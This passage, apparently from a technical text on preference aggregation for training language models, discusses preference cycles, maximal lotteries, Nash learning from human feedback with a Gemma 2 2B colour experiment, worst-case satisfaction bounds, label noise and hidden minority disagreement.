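They also proved that with at least three labellers, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Their proof assumes that people draw their rankings at random and that no answer is more than a fixed number of times as popular as another. Under these assumptions, adding answers creates many close contests, and a cycle anywhere in the set counts. We can therefore conclude little from the proof about training data with only a few answers per prompt. In a simulation with three answers, where the proportion of people holding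 each of the six possible rankings was random, about 6% of cases had a cycle.

Maximal lotteries, described earlier, avoid having to put a cycle in order by choosing among the answers at random. If $M$ is the table of margins, a maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ for which

$$p^{\top} M q \geq 0$$

for every other set of probabilities $q$. With three answers in a symmetrical cycle, each has a probability of one third.

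A scalar reward can't represent a maximal lottery that mixes several answers, because a model that fully maximises its reward always gives the highest-scoring answer. Nash learning from human feedback therefore trains the language model directly on pairwise preferences. It looks for a model whose answers people prefer to any other model's at least half the time. In the simplest setting, the solution is the maximal lottery.

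Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, compared the two approaches with Gemma 2 2B, a small pretrained model. The prompt asked for a favourite colour, with red, green and blue as the only options. They generated 2,048 comparisons from each of several artificial populations, then trained one copy of the model with a scalar reward model and another with a form of Nash learning.

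| Population | Trained on a scalar reward | Trained with Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| 40% rank red, green, blue; 60% rank blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| 40% prefer red to blue; 60% prefer blue to red | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three equal groups whose preferences form a cycle | Always one colour, here green | Each colour about a third of the time |

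In the first population, blue is the Condorcet winner, but for every five people, red wins seven comparisons and blue wins six. Adding green to the second population therefore changed the winner under the scalar reward, even though nobody's preference between red and blue changed. The experiment confirms the theory's prediction, but it used three one-word answers and perfectly consistent artificial voters, so it doesn't show that Nash learning produces a better chatbot.

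Another theoretical argument for maximal lotteries is based on people's average satisfaction. A comparison shows which answer someone prefers, but not by how much, so any rule may choose an answer far worse than the best one. Halpern and colleagues bound this loss in terms of a number $\eta$, which is larger when people more reliably choose the answer they value more. For large $\eta$, the best possible average satisfaction can be, in the worst case, about $\eta/2$ times what a maximal lottery achieves. With one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a smaller factor. For Borda's rule, the worst-case factor can be about $\eta$ or more. The typical loss may be much smaller.

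They also note that a maximal lottery's protection against copies covers only exact copies, and that very similar answers can still change the probabilities.

### Noise and real disagreement

If all the labels come from repeated calls to one judge, the disagreement is mostly noise, and it matters much less whether the reward model respects every majority. A judge with no preference between A and B would give A at least 51 of 100 votes 46% of the time. Training on all the votes preserves the information that such a pair is close, while training on the majority label treats it as a clear win. If the 100 voters in the earlier example were calls to one judge, B would be the safer choice, since A's lead over B could easily be chance.

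A developer doesn't have to store every vote separately. If a share $q$ of the votes on a pair prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$, and $\Delta = r_i - r_j$, the average loss per vote is

$$q\log(1 + e^{-\Delta}) + (1-q)\log(1 + e^{\Delta})$$

Whether a reward model is trained on all votes or on majority labels matters less when the judge's votes are nearly unanimous on most pairs. Maximal lotteries are a poor response to cycles caused by noise, because they would train a model to sometimes give worse answers even though collecting more votes might reveal the best one.

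If the labels come from people with different values, collecting more votes gives a more precise measure of their disagreement but does not resolve it. The kind of label then determines whether a compromise or the majority's favourite gets the highest reward.

A single judge that applies several criteria can also produce this kind of disagreement. Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as the voters. Pareto optimality then requires the reward model to give a higher reward to an answer that is better on every principle. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, but a developer can test for it by collecting verdicts on each principle separately and counting how often the reward model reverses a unanimous result.

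No rule in this section can detect certain disagreements. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) compares two populations that rank six language models. In the first, 60% of people rank them from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second, ten equal groups each have a different ranking. The vote shares on every pair are the same in both populations, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives the order *a* to *f* for both. The top three models include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of people like least. To detect such a minority, a developer has to record which labels came from the same person.
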